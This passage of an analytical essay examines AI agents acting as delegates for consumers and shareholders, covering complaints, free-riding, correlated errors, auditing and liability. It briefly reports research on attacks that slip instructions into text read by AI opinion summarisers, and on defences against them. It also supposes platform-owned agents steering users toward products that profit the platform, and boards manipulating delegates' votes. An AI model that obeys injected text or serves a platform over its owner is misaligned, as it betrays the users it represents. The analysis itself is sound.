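The same tools could also help a company's customers. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website she visited.

| Task | How a delegate would help | What it would not change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading terms | Finds the unusual clauses in seconds | She can usually only accept the terms or refuse |
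| Complaining | Files a detailed report when something goes wrong | The company may ignore it |
| Switching provider | Compares offers all year round | Rivals may have the same terms |
| Pooling claims | Finds other people with the same loss and joins them | Her contract may forbid a joint suit |

AI delegates help most clearly with complaints. In the earlier example, an AI product's fault cost each user 20 cents and a report took $5 worth of time, so nobody had a reason to report it. If a delegate can file the report for 1 cent, each user gains by reporting when nobody else does. In Diekmann's model, the chance that nobody reports then falls to about 5 percent. But if the developer needs more than about 64 reports before it acts, users who cannot coordinate still have no reason to file.

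Delegates would also make it easier to claim money from class action settlements. This would mostly change who receives the money, because the company pays the same amount however many people claim. Delegates could put more pressure on companies that require people to arbitrate separately, since a lawyer could sign up 40,000 clients much more cheaply. In 2021 Amazon dropped its arbitration clause after lawyers filed more than 75,000 individual claims against it.

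But complaints that take little effort may influence officials less. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Officials who receive a million letters written by AI delegates will find it hard to tell how many people care.

A delegate is useful only if it serves its owner. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue that if the companies that dominate search, communication and shopping also control people's AI agents, those companies will watch users more closely and make it harder for them to leave. A shop's own agent might recommend a product that costs the user $2 more because the shop earns $3 more on it, much as a controlling shareholder gains when the company overpays a supplier he owns.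 Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want users to control their agents, and call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Whether platforms may shut out competitors is already in dispute. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop Perplexity's agent from shopping on Amazon for users.

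Some economists expect AI agents to make bargaining much cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi, John Horton and three colleagues, refers to Ronald Coase's argument that people can bargain to an efficient result if bargaining costs nothing. AI agents could search for offers, negotiate and check that the other side keeps its promises. They could also flood markets with messages, and Shahidi and colleagues consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

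People would still free-ride even if AI delegates made bargaining easy. The $5 million campaign to stop a developer from using its subscribers' conversations would cost each of the 100 million subscribers 5 cents, and delegates could collect the money for almost nothing. But a delegate told to serve only its owner would refuse to pay, since the campaign almost certainly does not depend on her 5 cents. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when people can hide how much they value a shared project and nobody can force them to pay, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows. Delegates can, however, make contributing so easy that a mild sense of fairness is enough to get people to do it.

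### Who checks the delegate?

An AI delegate is also an agent, so a million people who use the same one are again dispersed principals. Suppose a fault makes it switch 4 percent of its votes to the board's side. An investor with 200 votes a year would see eight odd votes, each with a plausible explanation. Checking all 200 explanations for a minute each would cost her $100 of her time, far more than the votes are worth. Yet if a million users each own 100 shares in the $50 billion company, the fault switches 4 million votes and changes the margin by about two percentage points.

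A board that wants to win a close vote has more reason to influence an AI delegate than any user has to check it. An AI system that reads text written by others can mistake part of it for an instruction, although Fulay and colleagues describe AI representatives as "incorruptible". Gudiño-Rosero tested attacks that exploit this weakness on AI systems that summarise public opinion. Their success depended on how evenly opinion was divided and on the rhetoric the attacker used. He also studied defences, including detecting suspicious text and training the systems further.

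Having many delegates does not protect users from mistakes the delegates share. If each delegate's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two delegates have correlation ρ, the average error of n delegates has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). The average error of m independent voters has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so n delegates are equivalent to that many independent voters.

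| Delegates | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 4.98 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 100 | 5.00 |

If the votes of AI delegates have a correlation of 0.2, a million delegates carry about as much information as five independent voters. Suppose each voter or delegate is right 65 percent of the time. A majority of five independent voters is then right about 76 percent of the time. Under a standard model of correlated votes, a majority of the million delegates does about as well, while a majority of a million independent voters would almost never be wrong.

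The figure of 0.2 is an illustration, and the calculation applies only to errors. If a million owners want different things and their delegates vote accordingly, every vote adds information about what owners want. But shared errors seem likely. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicts that even the voting tools institutions build for themselves will rely on the same few underlying models.

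The advantage of sharing a delegate is that a single audit can serve everyone. A $1 million audit costs $1 each when split among a million users. But users will not organise to buy it, so the delegate's provider would probably choose and pay the auditor, which would create a conflict of interest.

### Disclosures written for machines

Mondaq advises boards to use consistent terms and plain explanations because AI tools may help to decide votes, and this would help human readers too. But companies can also adjust their wording to get a better reaction from the software. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and two colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023) that companies whose reports are often downloaded by software avoid words that text-analysis programs count as negative. A company might describe the purchases from the chief executive's brother as "established supplier relationships"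 so that the delegate finds nothing to flag. A delegate also cannot find what the company has left out of its accounts.

### Who pays when a delegate gets it wrong?

Fulay and colleagues say that the law has not yet settled who is responsible when an AI representative misstates an investor's wishes. A single wrong vote costs her almost nothing, so she would not sue. If a fault in a shared delegate reverses the result on a $1 billion question, each of the million users with 100 shares loses $200, or $200 million in total. A lawyer paid from the recovery might take that case, but he would have to prove that the fault changed the result, and the delegate's terms of service might rule out a class action.

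Regulators can act without waiting for users. The US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" for consumers, of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Fund managers who use AI to vote still owe duties to their clients, and Daly said this use must be open to audit.

### What happens to people's own judgement?

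People who hand over a decision may lose the ability to make it. Fulay and colleagues call this risk "gradual disempowerment" and note that retail investors have little to lose, since most of them do not vote now. The risk is greater for citizens, most of whom already vote in national elections, and for members of small groups who have been paying attention. *Slaying the Dragon* warns that people who trust an AI agent too much may fail to notice changes in their organisation or in the wider economy.

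Fulay and colleagues also think delegates might make investors more active by explaining surprising votes and pointing out the few proposals that touch on what an investor cares about most. But users of Anthropic's programming agent approved 93 percent of its requests, even though they have far more at stake in its work than a small shareholder has in a vote. If shareholders respond to their delegates the same way, few will correct a mistake.
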